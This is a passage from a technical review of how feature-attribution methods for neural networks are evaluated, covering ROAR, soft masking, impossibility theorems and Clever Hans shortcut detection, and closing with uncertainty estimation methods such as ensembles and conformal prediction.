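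On several large image datasets, many popular attribution methods did no better under ROAR than a random ranking of the pixels. Only VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which combine gradients from many noisy copies of a picture, beat the random ranking. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) later ran ROAR on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures. With Integrated Gradients, accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed.

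ROAR tests retrained networks rather than the one under study, so its results don't show that Integrated Gradients finds the wrong pixels. For example, the Fisher vector model depended on a watermark to recognise horse pictures. If an accurate attribution were used to choose which pixels to remove, the watermark would disappear from every marked picture, and a retrained model could learn to recognise the animals instead. Accuracy would hardly fall, so ROAR would rate the watermark as unimportant. Hooker and colleagues themselves note that when several features are completely redundant, accuracy may not fall until all of them are gone. *GANMEX* (2020) concludes that ROAR mainly indicates whether a method finds the key features of the dataset.

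*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the retrained model can also use the positions of the removed pixels as a cue to the class. If an attribution precisely covers a horse, removing those pixels leaves a horse-shaped hole, which the retrained model can learn to recognise.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR has a persistent bias towards blurry attributions. This is probably because neighbouring pixels have similar values, so a network can often reconstruct scattered missing pixels from those around them, but not a large missing patch. Smooth maps therefore cause a larger fall in accuracy, even if the scattered pixels mattered more to the original model. Consistent with this, smoothing one method's maps on CIFAR-10 improved its ROAR result to match the two best methods. The bias makes the poor result for Integrated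 Gradients hard to interpret, because its maps are typically grainy. The bias also affects ROAD, a related test that avoids retraining by filling in the removed pixels with more natural values.

ROAR is also limited by the compute it requires. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five removal levels with three repeats each, which took 120 training runs. It used CIFAR-10 because that many runs on ImageNet would have taken too much compute, and retraining a large language model 120 times is infeasible.

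### Soft masking and the amount of text it keeps

Soft-NC and Soft-NS, which Zhao and Shan proposed in 2024, instead use each word's attribution score, scaled to between 0 and 1, as a probability. Soft-NS measures sufficiency by keeping each word with a probability equal to its score and setting the embeddings of the other words to zero. Soft-NC measures comprehensiveness by removing each word with that probability.

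Let $d_{\text{keep}}$ and $d_{\text{remove}}$ be the distances between the model's original distribution over the next token and its distribution after each kind of masking. If $d_0$ is the distance after zeroing the entire input, then

$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\ d_0 - d_{\text{keep}})}{d_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{d_{\text{remove}}}{d_0}$$

Higher scores are better for both. If zeroing everything moves the distribution by 0.8 and keeping the high-scoring words leaves it 0.2 from the original, Soft-NS is 0.75.

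Huang and Chan found that these measures reward high scores regardless of which words have them. Suppose one method gives three words the scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and another gives the same words 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Soft-NS keeps an average of 2.4 words for the first method and 0.9 for the second. The first method will probably preserve more of the output, although both rank the words identically. Soft-NC has the same bias because it removes an average of 2.4 words for the first method and 0.9 for the second.

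In an experiment with film reviews and a Llama model, random scores achieved a better Soft-NS than every method tested except the researchers' own, Grad-ELLM. Random scores kept 80 words on average and reached 0.132, while Grad-ELLM kept 62 and reached 0.138, and DeepLIFT kept 20 and reached 0.087.

Their correction raises all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average equals a fixed retention rate $\pi$:

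$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of word $i$ and $m$ is the number of words. For a retention rate of one half, raising the scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 to a power of about 3.28 gives 0.71, 0.48 and 0.31. Raising 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 to a power of about 0.54 gives 0.69, 0.52 and 0.29. Both methods now keep 1.5 words on average, and their scores are nearly the same. Huang and Chan repeat the test for retention rates from 5% to 95% and report the area under the resulting curve.

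With the correction, no method dominates on sufficiency. Only gradient times input ranked in the top three of the eight methods on both language models. Grad-ELLM led on comprehensiveness, where random scores did better than three of the eight methods on one model.

Most of the advantage over random scores appears only when the test keeps more than half of the text. Huang and Chan leave open whether this happens because the models need that much context or because the methods rank the most important words incorrectly. The correction makes the comparison fairer, but a sentence with zeroed embeddings is still unlike natural text.

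In a transformer, masking a word changes the attention weights of the remaining words, so the model may start using evidence it had ignored. Huang and Chan's main results allow this, but a second version of the test keeps the attention weights from the original run. Letting the weights change identifies words that could be useful to the model after masking, while keeping them fixed stays closer to the computation that produced the original output.

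### Models trained on masked inputs

Masked inputs can confuse a model that has never seen any, so another solution is to include them in its training. Unlike ROAR, this needs only one training run, and the researcher tests each attribution on the same model it explains.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) includes this requirement in its definition of faithfulness. Under this definition, an attribution is faithful relative to a stated set of interventions, such as masking a token, if its scores predict the effect of every intervention in the set to within a stated tolerance (agreement) and if training prepared the model for the altered inputs (validity).

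In the toy example, leave-one-out scores exactly match the effects of removing single words. If the set of interventions also includes removing both words, the largest error is 3 for leave-one-out and 1.5 for the Shapley values. With a tolerance of 2, only the Shapley values would pass on this larger set. Whether a method counts as faithful under this definition depends on the interventions and the tolerance, so anyone who claims faithfulness has to specify both.

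Most of the tests described so far fail the validity requirement. If a model never saw zeroed embeddings or black patches in training, even an attribution that perfectly matched their effects would describe only how the model extrapolates.

Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter masked diffusion model, to satisfy both conditions. Training replaces a random share of the tokens, from none to all, with a mask token, and the model learns to restore the originals. Masking a word to measure its effect therefore produces a kind of input the model saw in training. They report that the model came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times more compute. Those models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate how masking affects performance.

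However, a mask that is valid in this sense doesn't necessarily represent the absence of a word. Every mask in Steerling-8B's training hid a real token, which encouraged the model to infer the hidden word from the context. In the four phrases discussed earlier, "not" occurs only as part of "not good". A model trained to fill in masks on this data would infer "good" next to "not", so masking "good" would have almost no effect. Deleting the word would still change the toy model's score by 1. Masking is appropriate for testing what the model loses when a word is hidden, but testing how it would respond to a shorter text requires deleting the word.

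Fine-tuning can prepare other language models for masked inputs. Madsen and colleagues cite earlier work that did this, but they expect weaker guarantees than from pretraining. Fine-tuning also changes the model, so an attribution that then passes the test explains the fine-tuned version and may not explain the one already in use. The surrogate network of Rezaee and colleagues has a similar limitation, because training it on masked prompts doesn't prepare the original model for them.

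### Tests with a known answer

Another way to avoid the problem is to use a model whose correct attribution is at least partly known. Poolpol and colleagues cite the sanity checks of Adebayo and colleagues, who showed that some attribution methods are insensitive to a model's weights or to its training labels. One check replaces the trained weights with random numbers and computes the attribution again. A network with random weights has learned nothing about horses, so a heatmap that still outlines the horse can't be evidence of what the trained network learned.

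Gradient times input could fail this check because it always gives black pixels a score of zero, so a white horse on a black background stands out whatever the weights are. The other check is to train a network on randomly shuffled labels, which forces it to memorise the pictures, and see whether the attributions change.

Passing these checks doesn't establish faithfulness. A method that used the weights as the seed for a random number generator would produce completely different maps for the two networks, and neither map would mean anything.

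A stronger test is to plant a feature that the model has to use. Hasić and colleagues did this with digit classifiers, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues did it by hiding malicious instructions in prompts. Hooker and colleagues similarly validated ROAR on artificial data in which they knew the informative features. When a ranking put these features last, accuracy stayed constant until they had removed 75% of the inputs and began removing the informative ones.

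Planting a feature in the data doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. Both PASCAL classifiers received horse pictures with the same watermark, but only the Fisher vector model relied on it. An evaluation that expected both attributions to highlight the watermark would have marked the deep network's correct map as wrong. Researchers therefore have to remove the other features the model could use, as with the digits, or confirm by editing that the model uses the planted one. Planted features also tend to be strong and confined to one place, so a method that finds them may still miss evidence spread across a whole document.

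An expert's annotation is a poor substitute for a known answer. In the MRI study, most class-specific methods highlighted the lesion in malignant cases, but their deletion scores differed considerably. An attribution that accurately outlines the lesion is therefore plausible, but not necessarily faithful.

### When methods disagree

When the correct attribution isn't known, people often compare the results of several methods. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that different methods tend to give widely different explanations. Methods can disagree even when each result is correct by its method's own definition. In the toy model, "good" gets a score of −1 from leave-one-out, −0.125 from Expected Gradients and 0.5 from Shapley values.

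A majority vote among attribution methods wouldn't settle such a disagreement. With the empty phrase as the baseline, Integrated Gradients, AttnLRP and Shapley values all give "good" a score of 0.5 because they split the interaction equally. Their agreement is not evidence of what happens when someone deletes the word.

Disagreement between methods matters more when the person choosing the method has an interest in the result. A lender could try several methods and report the one that assigns the least importance to a protected characteristic. Günther and colleagues also cite work showing that malicious providers can manipulate many explanation methods, and that auditing explanations afterwards is hard.

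### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proved that some conclusions don't follow from attribution scores. The result covers methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change from the baseline, and linearity includes Shapley's additivity axiom.

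The toy model illustrates the problem. Compare it with a purely additive model:

$$f = 2g - 0.5n - 3ng, \qquad h = 0.5g - 2n$$

Both $f$ and $h$ give "not good" a score of −1.5 and the empty phrase a score of 0. Their Shapley values are also identical, at 0.5 for "good" and −2 for "not", and so are their Integrated Gradients. But removing "good" raises the score of $f$ by 1 and lowers the score of $h$ by 0.5. Someone who sees only the attribution has to make the same prediction for both models about whether the score will rise or fall, and it will be wrong for one of them. If they guess at random, predicting a rise with probability $q$, they are right about $f$ with probability $q$ and about $h$ with probability $1-q$, so their average accuracy over the two models is 1/2, the same as a coin toss.

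Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general version for continuous inputs, which concerns how a model behaves near the input. The class of possible models must be rich enough to contain pairs like this one, which have the same attributions but behave differently nearby. Neural networks easily meet this condition. The theorem applies to identifying spurious features and to recourse, where a person wants to know what to change to get a different decision.

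The theorem is about what one can infer from the Shapley values alone. Someone who already knew that the model was additive could use them to correctly predict the effect of removing "good". The theorem doesn't show that the values are incorrect, because they still divide the total of −1.5 exactly as their axioms require. It also doesn't establish how often two trained networks differ as much as $f$ and $h$.

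It also leaves out methods that aren't complete, such as the plain gradient. The slopes at "not good" are −1 and −3.5 for $f$ but 0.5 and −2 for $h$, so the gradient does distinguish the models. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first defining the question and then running the model repeatedly on inputs chosen to answer it. Here a single run without "good" is enough. Questions about combinations of many features can again require an impractical number of runs.

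Günther and colleagues prove a broader result that covers gradients. They compare all the functions a model could be, given its prediction for one input, with the subset that also matches the explanation. They call the explanation informative only if this subset is less complex, as measured by how well its functions can fit random labels. Knowing the slope at one point excludes many functions, but those that remain can still vary freely everywhere else. A gradient is therefore uninformative if the model is known only to be differentiable. SHAP is likewise uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth.

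This is a demanding standard, because the gradient still gives the exact slope at the chosen point, which is sometimes all the user wants. The paper's more useful results are the conditions under which explanations become informative. Gradients are informative if the model's slopes and curvature are known to be small, and SHAP is informative for shallow trees. The provider can also make an explanation informative by guaranteeing that it holds throughout a region around the input. The proofs are for tabular data, and Günther and colleagues leave the implications for image classifiers to future work.

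*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) notes that Bilodeau and colleagues rely on complicated functions, and proves that scores for individual features can fail even on simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It proposes scoring groups of features instead. In the toy model, treating "not good" as one feature removes the interaction problem, because the interaction no longer has to be divided between two words. Finding the right groups is difficult, and for long texts it requires a search such as SPEX.

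*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) considers correlated features across several models. Suppose every horse picture had the watermark. Two training runs might then produce equally accurate models, one relying mainly on the watermark and the other on the animal. No single ranking that puts one feature above the other could be faithful to both models. The paper verifies its proof with Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments. But the contradiction arises only if the ranking has to stay the same when the model changes, and someone who wants to know whether a particular model uses the watermark needs a ranking that can change with the model.

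## Finding patterns and shortcuts across many inputs

Even a faithful heatmap describes only one prediction, so it cannot show that a model generally relies on a watermark. Supporting that claim requires collecting attributions over a dataset, finding what recurs in them and testing whether it affects the model's predictions. A feature pattern is a feature, or combination of features, that a model relies on across many inputs.

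Many researchers call reliance on a shortcut the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early 20th-century Germany that appeared to do arithmetic. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* recounts how the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was responding to unintentional cues from his handler. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans could not answer when he couldn't see the questioner's face.

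### Clustering heatmaps

Averaging the heatmaps for a class hides the differences between pictures. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that a network recognised some ships by the wheelhouse and others by the sails or the bow, but the average ship heatmap highlighted the centre of the picture.

Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) sorts heatmaps into groups. It computes an LRP heatmap for every picture of a class and shrinks the heatmaps to the same small size. Spectral clustering then links similar heatmaps and looks for groups with many internal links and few links to other groups. If there were four groups with no links between them, a matrix built from the links would have four eigenvalues equal to zero. A few stray links make these eigenvalues slightly larger, but the jump from the fourth to the fifth still suggests the number of groups. A person then looks at pictures from each group.

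SpRAy sorted the Fisher vector model's heatmaps for horse pictures into four groups. One group highlighted a horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding. The other two both highlighted the watermark, one in portrait pictures and one in landscape pictures, probably because the watermark appears in a different place in each format. Separate groups therefore don't always correspond to different features.

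SpRAy also found a shortcut in the deep network that had passed the watermark test. That network accepts only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the others at the borders. The borders of aeroplane pictures are mostly plain blue sky, and the network had learned to use the padding there as evidence for "aeroplane". The researchers had already looked through heatmaps for all twenty classes by hand and missed this. Changing the padding strongly changed the network's output, which confirmed that the network relied on it.

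Clustering works best when a shortcut affects only some of the pictures. If every horse picture had a watermark in the same corner and the model always used it, the heatmaps could form a single group, and the clustering would not show whether the model relied on the watermark or the animal. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) tested SpRAy on handwritten digits with a planted colour artifact, and the heatmaps of models that had learned the artifact split clearly into groups. The paper then used the separation between groups as a score to look for possible shortcuts in ImageNet.

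### Concepts inside the model

A heatmap that highlights a horse's legs doesn't show whether the model responded to their shape, their colour or the grass between them. Fel (2024) argues in *Sparks of Explainability* that attribution methods show which parts of an image a vision model relies on, but not what it detects there. In tests with users, Fel found that heatmaps were enough to identify biases in simple cases but were of little use in complex ones.

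One alternative is to break down the model's activations into concepts, which are internal features that recur across many pictures. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) applies this to a picture of an astronaut on the Moon that a classifier labelled "shovel". The method traced the label to two concepts, "dirt", which is common in pictures of shovels, and "ski pants", which people often wear when they shovel snow. A heatmap that highlighted the astronaut's trousers couldn't show that the model had treated them as ski pants.

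Fel shows that such methods have two steps. The first is dictionary learning, which looks for directions that can be combined to approximate the model's activations. The second scores how much each direction contributes to the output. This is attribution with internal features in place of pixels, so the scores need the same kind of testing as a heatmap. The names given to directions can also be wrong, since "ski pants" is a person's interpretation of the pictures that activate one direction.

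### A pipeline for a vision model

Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, carry out all the steps on CLIP. They ran the ImageNet training pictures through CLIP's image encoder and took the summary vector that it produces for each picture after the last transformer block. A sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild its input from a few active parts, then decomposed each vector $\mathbf{x}$:

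$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_i a_i \mathbf{v}_i + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$$

Each direction $\mathbf{v}_i$ is an internal feature and $a_i$ is its activation in this picture. The vector $\mathbf{b}$ is constant, and $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$ is the part the autoencoder fails to reproduce. The researchers used 30,000 directions but kept only the 64 largest activations for each picture, so each picture has a short list of internal features.

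CLIP's output for a picture and a text is the cosine similarity $y$ between their embeddings. Dreyer and colleagues score internal feature $j$ by its activation times its gradient, $a_j\,\partial y/\partial a_j$, which estimates how much $y$ would fall if $a_j$ were zero. Logit Lens takes less compute and compares the feature's direction $\mathbf{v}_j$ with the text, without accounting for the rest of the picture.

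Suppose a picture's embedding consists of 3 units of a "horse" direction and 4 units of a "fence" direction at right angles to it, and the text "horse" points exactly along the first. The similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. Logit Lens gives "horse" a score of 1 and "fence" a score of 0, even though removing the fence component would raise the similarity from 0.6 to 1. Activation times gradient gives 0.384 and −0.384. This correctly shows that the fence lowers the similarity, but it understates the effect of the "horse" direction, whose removal would lower the similarity by 0.6. The two scores sum to zero because rescaling the whole embedding leaves the cosine unchanged, and the same happens with gradient times input and layer normalisation.

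To name an internal feature, the researchers collected the pictures that activated it most and averaged their embeddings from a separate, smaller CLIP model. They compared this average $\bar{x}_j$ with the embedding $t$ of each candidate label, taken from a long list of ImageNet class names:

$$s_j(t) = \cos(\bar{x}_j, t) - \cos(\bar{x}_j, t_{\text{empty}})$$

The second term, the similarity to an empty prompt, is the same for every label, so it doesn't affect which label scores highest. It shows whether even the best label fits better than no label. The naming model is also a CLIP model, so it may share some of the confusions that the analysis is supposed to find.

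Two rules then select internal features for inspection. The first selects those with a high attribution score but a poor match to the expected labels. The second selects those whose score in a new picture is more than three standard deviations above their average in a reference set. If a watermark feature had an average score of 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.005, a score of 0.04 would be six standard deviations above the average. But if the reference pictures of horses all had watermarks, a high score would be normal and the second rule would miss the feature.

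To check the scores, Dreyer and colleagues set internal features to zero in order of importance. The similarity (lower is better) averaged about 0.17 with activation times gradient, 0.20 with Logit Lens and 0.25 with a random order. Integrated Gradients did about as well as activation times gradient, and so did Logit Lens multiplied by the activation. Most of the gain over plain Logit Lens therefore seems to come from accounting for how active each internal feature is.

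The pipeline found hundreds of unexpected internal features in several versions of CLIP. Many were linked to words with more than one meaning, compound nouns, text in the images, or dataset artifacts. For instance, a feature for construction machinery could raise the score of "crane" when the user means the bird. In a separate study of skin lesions, a classifier trained on CLIP's embeddings relied on the background. Correcting this made the classifier more robust, which is stronger evidence of a shortcut than the scores alone.

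### A pipeline for a language model

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) tested this kind of analysis on sentences from film reviews, using GPT-2 Small, a language model with only 124 million parameters. At the last token of each sentence, a sparse autoencoder decomposed the activations after layer 7 into 32,768 internal features.

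GPT-2 doesn't output a sentiment label, so Xie and Al-Moubayed trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict the sentiment from the internal features. A linear probe classified 76% of sentences correctly. A second probe, a small neural network, used only 116 internal features that were active in at least 5% of sentences and had a nonzero weight in the linear probe. They then attributed each probe's output to its internal features with SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input.

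The usual way to name an internal feature is to collect the passages that activate it most and have a person or a language model describe what they have in common. Xie and Al-Moubayed point out that this shows which contexts activate the feature, but not how the feature affects the output.

To measure the effects, they set one internal feature to zero or increased it, converted the result back into layer-7 activations and ran the rest of GPT-2. They recorded the change in the logit difference ("wonderful" minus "awful"). The comparison run also passed through the autoencoder, but without the edit, so the autoencoder's own errors didn't count as effects.

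On the neural probe, the three attribution methods' rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80. But when the researchers increased each of the 116 internal features at the last token, the attributions correlated with the size of the effects at only 0.20 to 0.28. Their correlations with the direction of the effects were between −0.16 and −0.03, and none of these was statistically significant. Agreement between the methods was therefore poor evidence that they had found the features that influenced GPT-2.

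Part of the gap comes from the set-up, because the attributions explain the probe and the edits test GPT-2. The probe may use an internal feature that predicts sentiment but has no influence on GPT-2's choice between "wonderful" and "awful". Averaging is another problem. For the linear probe, the average score of internal feature $j$ over the evaluated sentences is

$$\Phi_j = w_j\,\big(\bar{a}_j^{\,\text{evaluated}} - \bar{a}_j^{\,\text{background}}\big)$$

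where $w_j$ is its weight in the probe and the other terms are its average activations in the evaluated sentences and in the background sentences that serve as the baseline. Both sets come from the same collection of reviews, so the difference should be close to zero and its sign largely a matter of chance. The plain weights $w_j$, which leave out this difference, had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction of the effects, compared with −0.05 for the averaged attributions.

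Scores for individual sentences avoid this cancellation. They indicated the direction of the effects better than the averaged scores did, although still weakly. Among internal features active in a sentence, their average correlation with direction was 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural one, compared with −0.31 and −0.44 for the averaged scores. The averaged scores were better for the size of the effects on the neural probe, with a correlation of 0.37 compared with 0.08.

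Xie and Al-Moubayed also tested edits with a known effect on the sentiment. They either deleted the sentiment word from a sentence or added a sentiment clause to a neutral one, then checked whether the attributions ranked the internal features that had changed above randomly chosen ones. The AUROC was 0.792 for insertions but 0.520 for deletions, barely above chance. GPT-2's output moved in the expected direction for 77% of the deletions, so most of them did affect the model.

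The researchers suggest that a deletion changes many internal features slightly, which makes each change hard to detect. Position may also matter, because the inserted clause always came at the end, near the token where the researchers read the activations, while a deleted word could be anywhere in the sentence. The experiment covers only one small model, one layer and one task, so it gives a reason to test such attributions on larger models but doesn't measure how they perform there.

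### Shortcuts in models trained without labels

If a foundation model relies on a shortcut, every classifier built on it can inherit it. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, by Kauffmann and colleagues, looks for such shortcuts before anyone has chosen a task. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the final version in 2025 as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*.

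Without a task there is no class score to attribute, so BiLRP attributes the similarity between the model's representations of two pictures. To compute this similarity, each number in one representation is multiplied by the corresponding number in the other, and the products are added. BiLRP traces both factors of each product back to the pixels and divides the product among pairs of regions, one from each picture. Suppose one of these numbers is 2 for the first of two X-rays and 3 for the second. If LRP traces the 2 to printed text (1.5) and the lungs (0.5), and the 3 entirely to printed text, then 4.5 of the product of 6 comes from text in both pictures, and 1.5 comes from the lungs in the first and text in the second.

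Kauffmann and colleagues applied BiLRP to PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images, and found that it gave X-rays of COVID patients high similarity scores because of text-like annotations. A COVID classifier built on PubMedCLIP had an accuracy of 88.6%, averaged over the two classes. The classifier made no errors on one of the two image collections. On the other, it misclassified 40% of the negative cases as COVID, although the test set had only 25 such cases.

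The researchers measured the effect of shortcuts on accuracy more directly with pictures of trucks and fish from ImageNet. BiLRP had shown that CLIP compared garbage trucks by a logo in the corner, and that all three models trained without labels responded to people in fish pictures instead of the fish. The table gives the percentage accuracy of classifiers built on each model before and after the logo or the people stopped helping to tell the classes apart.

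| Model | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo on every picture | Fish, original | Fish, only pictures with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Trained with labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

The differences fit how each model learned. Text in a picture often helped CLIP match the picture with its caption. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learned to recognise different crops of the same picture, and a person in the centre was enough for that. Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that these shortcuts came more from the training method than from the data.

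Removing the parts of an early CLIP layer that responded most to text raised accuracy on trucks with the added logo from 80.5% to 85.0%, without lowering accuracy on the original pictures. This confirms that the text-sensitive parts caused the loss of accuracy. All the models were versions of ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, so the size of these effects may differ in current vision transformers.

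### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

These successes suggest that attribution can reveal unknown shortcuts, but they don't show how many it misses. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, measured this with planted shortcuts. For example, they added a hospital tag to every hand X-ray of a pre-puberty child and trained a model to estimate bone age. They counted a model as reliant on the tag if adding the tag to other X-rays changed more than 85% of its predictions to "pre-puberty", and as normal if it changed less than 10%.

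When the tag was in the picture, the heatmaps of both reliant and normal models usually highlighted it. In a similar test with dog breeds, the researchers compared gradient heatmaps with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, using a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images. The reliant model scored 0.71 and the normal model 0.76, so someone who saw the tag highlighted could easily have rejected the normal model.

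The researchers also compared heatmaps from the two kinds of model on pictures without the tag, to simulate an engineer who doesn't know about it. They conclude that the methods can't reliably detect an unknown shortcut. However, for three of the four attribution methods, the similarity between the heatmaps was only 0.32 to 0.42, so either the shortcut had changed the heatmaps or the two models differed for other reasons. Still, an engineer usually has only one model and can't make this comparison, and a heatmap can't highlight a tag that isn't in the picture.

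Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 for "definitely not" to 5 for "definitely". The median rating for a model with a shortcut was 4 without explanations and 3 with SmoothGrad heatmaps, whether or not participants had been warned about possible shortcuts. The only group that clearly rejected the model, with a median of 2, had been warned and saw scores for how much the model relied on named concepts, including the shortcut. Someone has to name the shortcut before a method like this can test for it.

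*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, against the general conclusion, that some explanations may detect unknown shortcuts. It compares explanations from models with and without a shortcut, so a positive result would show that the explanations contain information about the shortcut. An engineer with a single model would still have to recognise the shortcut without that comparison.

SpRAy's discovery of the aeroplane padding is compatible with Adebayo and colleagues' results. The padding was present in the analysed pictures, in a fixed position, and SpRAy compared many heatmaps from the same model by clustering them. A tag that is absent from the available pictures meets none of these conditions.

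Adebayo and colleagues also planted a blur in the background, and the attribution methods did poorly on it even when the researchers knew it was there. Pixel heatmaps show where something is, but a blur is spread over much of the picture. In some cases, attributing the output to features other than pixels solves this problem. Kauffmann and colleagues studied a detector of manufacturing defects that measures how far a picture is from pictures of intact products. The pixel heatmaps mostly highlighted the defects, with some relevance scattered over the background. They then attributed the output to spatial frequencies, which separate fine detail from coarse shapes, and traced the scattered relevance to very fine detail unrelated to the defects.

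An edit confirmed that this mattered. Resizing the pictures with a smoother method that removes such detail raised the share of defects the detector missed from 4% to 26%, even though picture quality improved. Adding a blur step at the input restored most of the performance. The analysis worked because someone thought to use frequencies as features, which again required an idea of what to look for.

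### Why uncertainty estimates can miss shortcuts

Uncertainty estimates don't require anyone to guess the shortcut, so they might seem a useful backup. But a shortcut that held throughout training makes a model confident. Training chooses the weights $\theta$ that minimise the average loss on the training data:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{train}}}\big[\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x), y)\big]$$

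For classifiers, the loss is usually $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct label. If a watermark appears on every horse picture and on no others, a model that uses only the watermark can bring this loss close to zero. The loss depends only on $p$, not on whether the model used the watermark or the horse. Raising $p$ from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the loss from 0.105 to 0.010, so training rewards greater confidence even when it comes from the watermark.

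Suppose the resulting model applies a logistic function to the score $10w - 5$ to get the probability of "horse", where $w$ is 1 if the watermark is present and 0 otherwise. The probability is 99.3% with the watermark and 0.7% without it. On test pictures with the same watermarks, the model is always right and its confidence is nearly perfectly calibrated. On new photographs without watermarks, it labels every horse "not horse" with 99.3% confidence. It is equally confident about every picture, right or wrong, so the AUROC of its uncertainty is 0.5.

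An ensemble measures uncertainty by how much several models disagree, so it helps only if the models learned different features. If they all learned the watermark, they would agree on the wrong answer. The two PASCAL classifiers would have disagreed about a horse picture with the watermark cut out, because only the Fisher vector model relied on it. Several Fisher vector models trained on the same pictures might well have agreed.

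Checking for out-of-distribution inputs may not help either. The training data contains plenty of horses and plenty of pictures without watermarks, so a photograph of a horse without a watermark is unusual only in combining the two. A model that has learned to detect only the watermark would treat this photograph like any other picture without one.

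## Estimating a model's uncertainty

The simplest uncertainty estimate for a classifier is its softmax confidence, the probability it gives its top class. This takes no extra computation, but it is not guaranteed to match how often the model is right. For the model that used only the watermark, confidence was as high for wrong answers as for right ones. Other methods rescale the confidence, compare several predictions for the same input, or return a set of classes that is likely to include the correct one.

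### Rescaling, ensembles and conformal sets

Temperature scaling corrects a classifier that is too confident, or not confident enough, on average. It divides every logit $z_i$ by a temperature $T$ before applying softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

With a logit of 4 for "horse" and 0 for "cow", the confidence in "horse" is 98% at a temperature $T$ of 1 and 88% at a temperature of 2. $T$ is usually chosen by minimising the loss on labelled pictures that the classifier was not trained on. Changing $T$ never changes the top class, so accuracy stays the same. But a single temperature can't separate confident errors from confident right answers, and a temperature that suits pictures from one source may not suit pictures from another.

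Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles compare several predictions for the same input. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network many times, switching off different random parts each time. Bykov, Müller and colleagues used the same method to obtain several attributions for one picture. A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained separately from different random starting weights. Both methods average the individual predictions to get the final one and use their spread as a measure of uncertainty.

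Both are substitutes for Bayesian averaging, which would weight the prediction of every possible set of weights $\theta$ by its probability given the training data $D$:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\,p(\theta \mid D)\,d\theta$$

This integral is intractable for all but the simplest networks. In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) note that fast approximations often differ substantially from slower, more exact ones, so neither dropout nor an ensemble guarantees correct probabilities. They consider deep ensembles the gold standard. Networks trained separately can reach quite different solutions, while the versions produced by dropout all come from one set of trained weights.

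Whether an ensemble is worth the extra computation depends on the task. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared many methods in *probly*, using ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet. A single network was highly competitive when the classifier could decline the pictures it was least certain about, but deep ensembles clearly did better at detecting pictures from very different datasets, such as close-ups of textures.

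Conformal prediction does come with a guarantee. It returns a set of classes $C(x)$, and the user chooses how often the set may miss the right one. Suppose the limit is 10% and there are 99 labelled calibration pictures. For each picture, one computes 1 minus the probability of the correct class and sorts the results. If the 90th smallest is 0.85, the set for a new picture includes every class with a probability of at least 0.15. A picture with 0.6 for "horse", 0.3 for "cow" and 0.1 for "dog" gets the set "horse or cow". Karimi, Meyappan and Samavi (2026), in *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy*, state the guarantee for an allowed miss rate $\alpha$ as

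$$P\big(y_{\text{new}} \in C(x_{\text{new}})\big) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

This guarantee holds for any classifier, because a poor one produces larger sets. But the new picture and the calibration pictures must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as when they are all random draws from the same source. If every calibration picture of a horse has the watermark and the new ones don't, the guarantee no longer applies, and the watermark model would return a set containing only "not horse" for every new horse.

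The guarantee is also an average over inputs. If camels make up 5% of the pictures, the sets could include the right class for 93% of the other animals but only 40% of the camels and still reach 90% overall.

### Splitting the entropy of an ensemble

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

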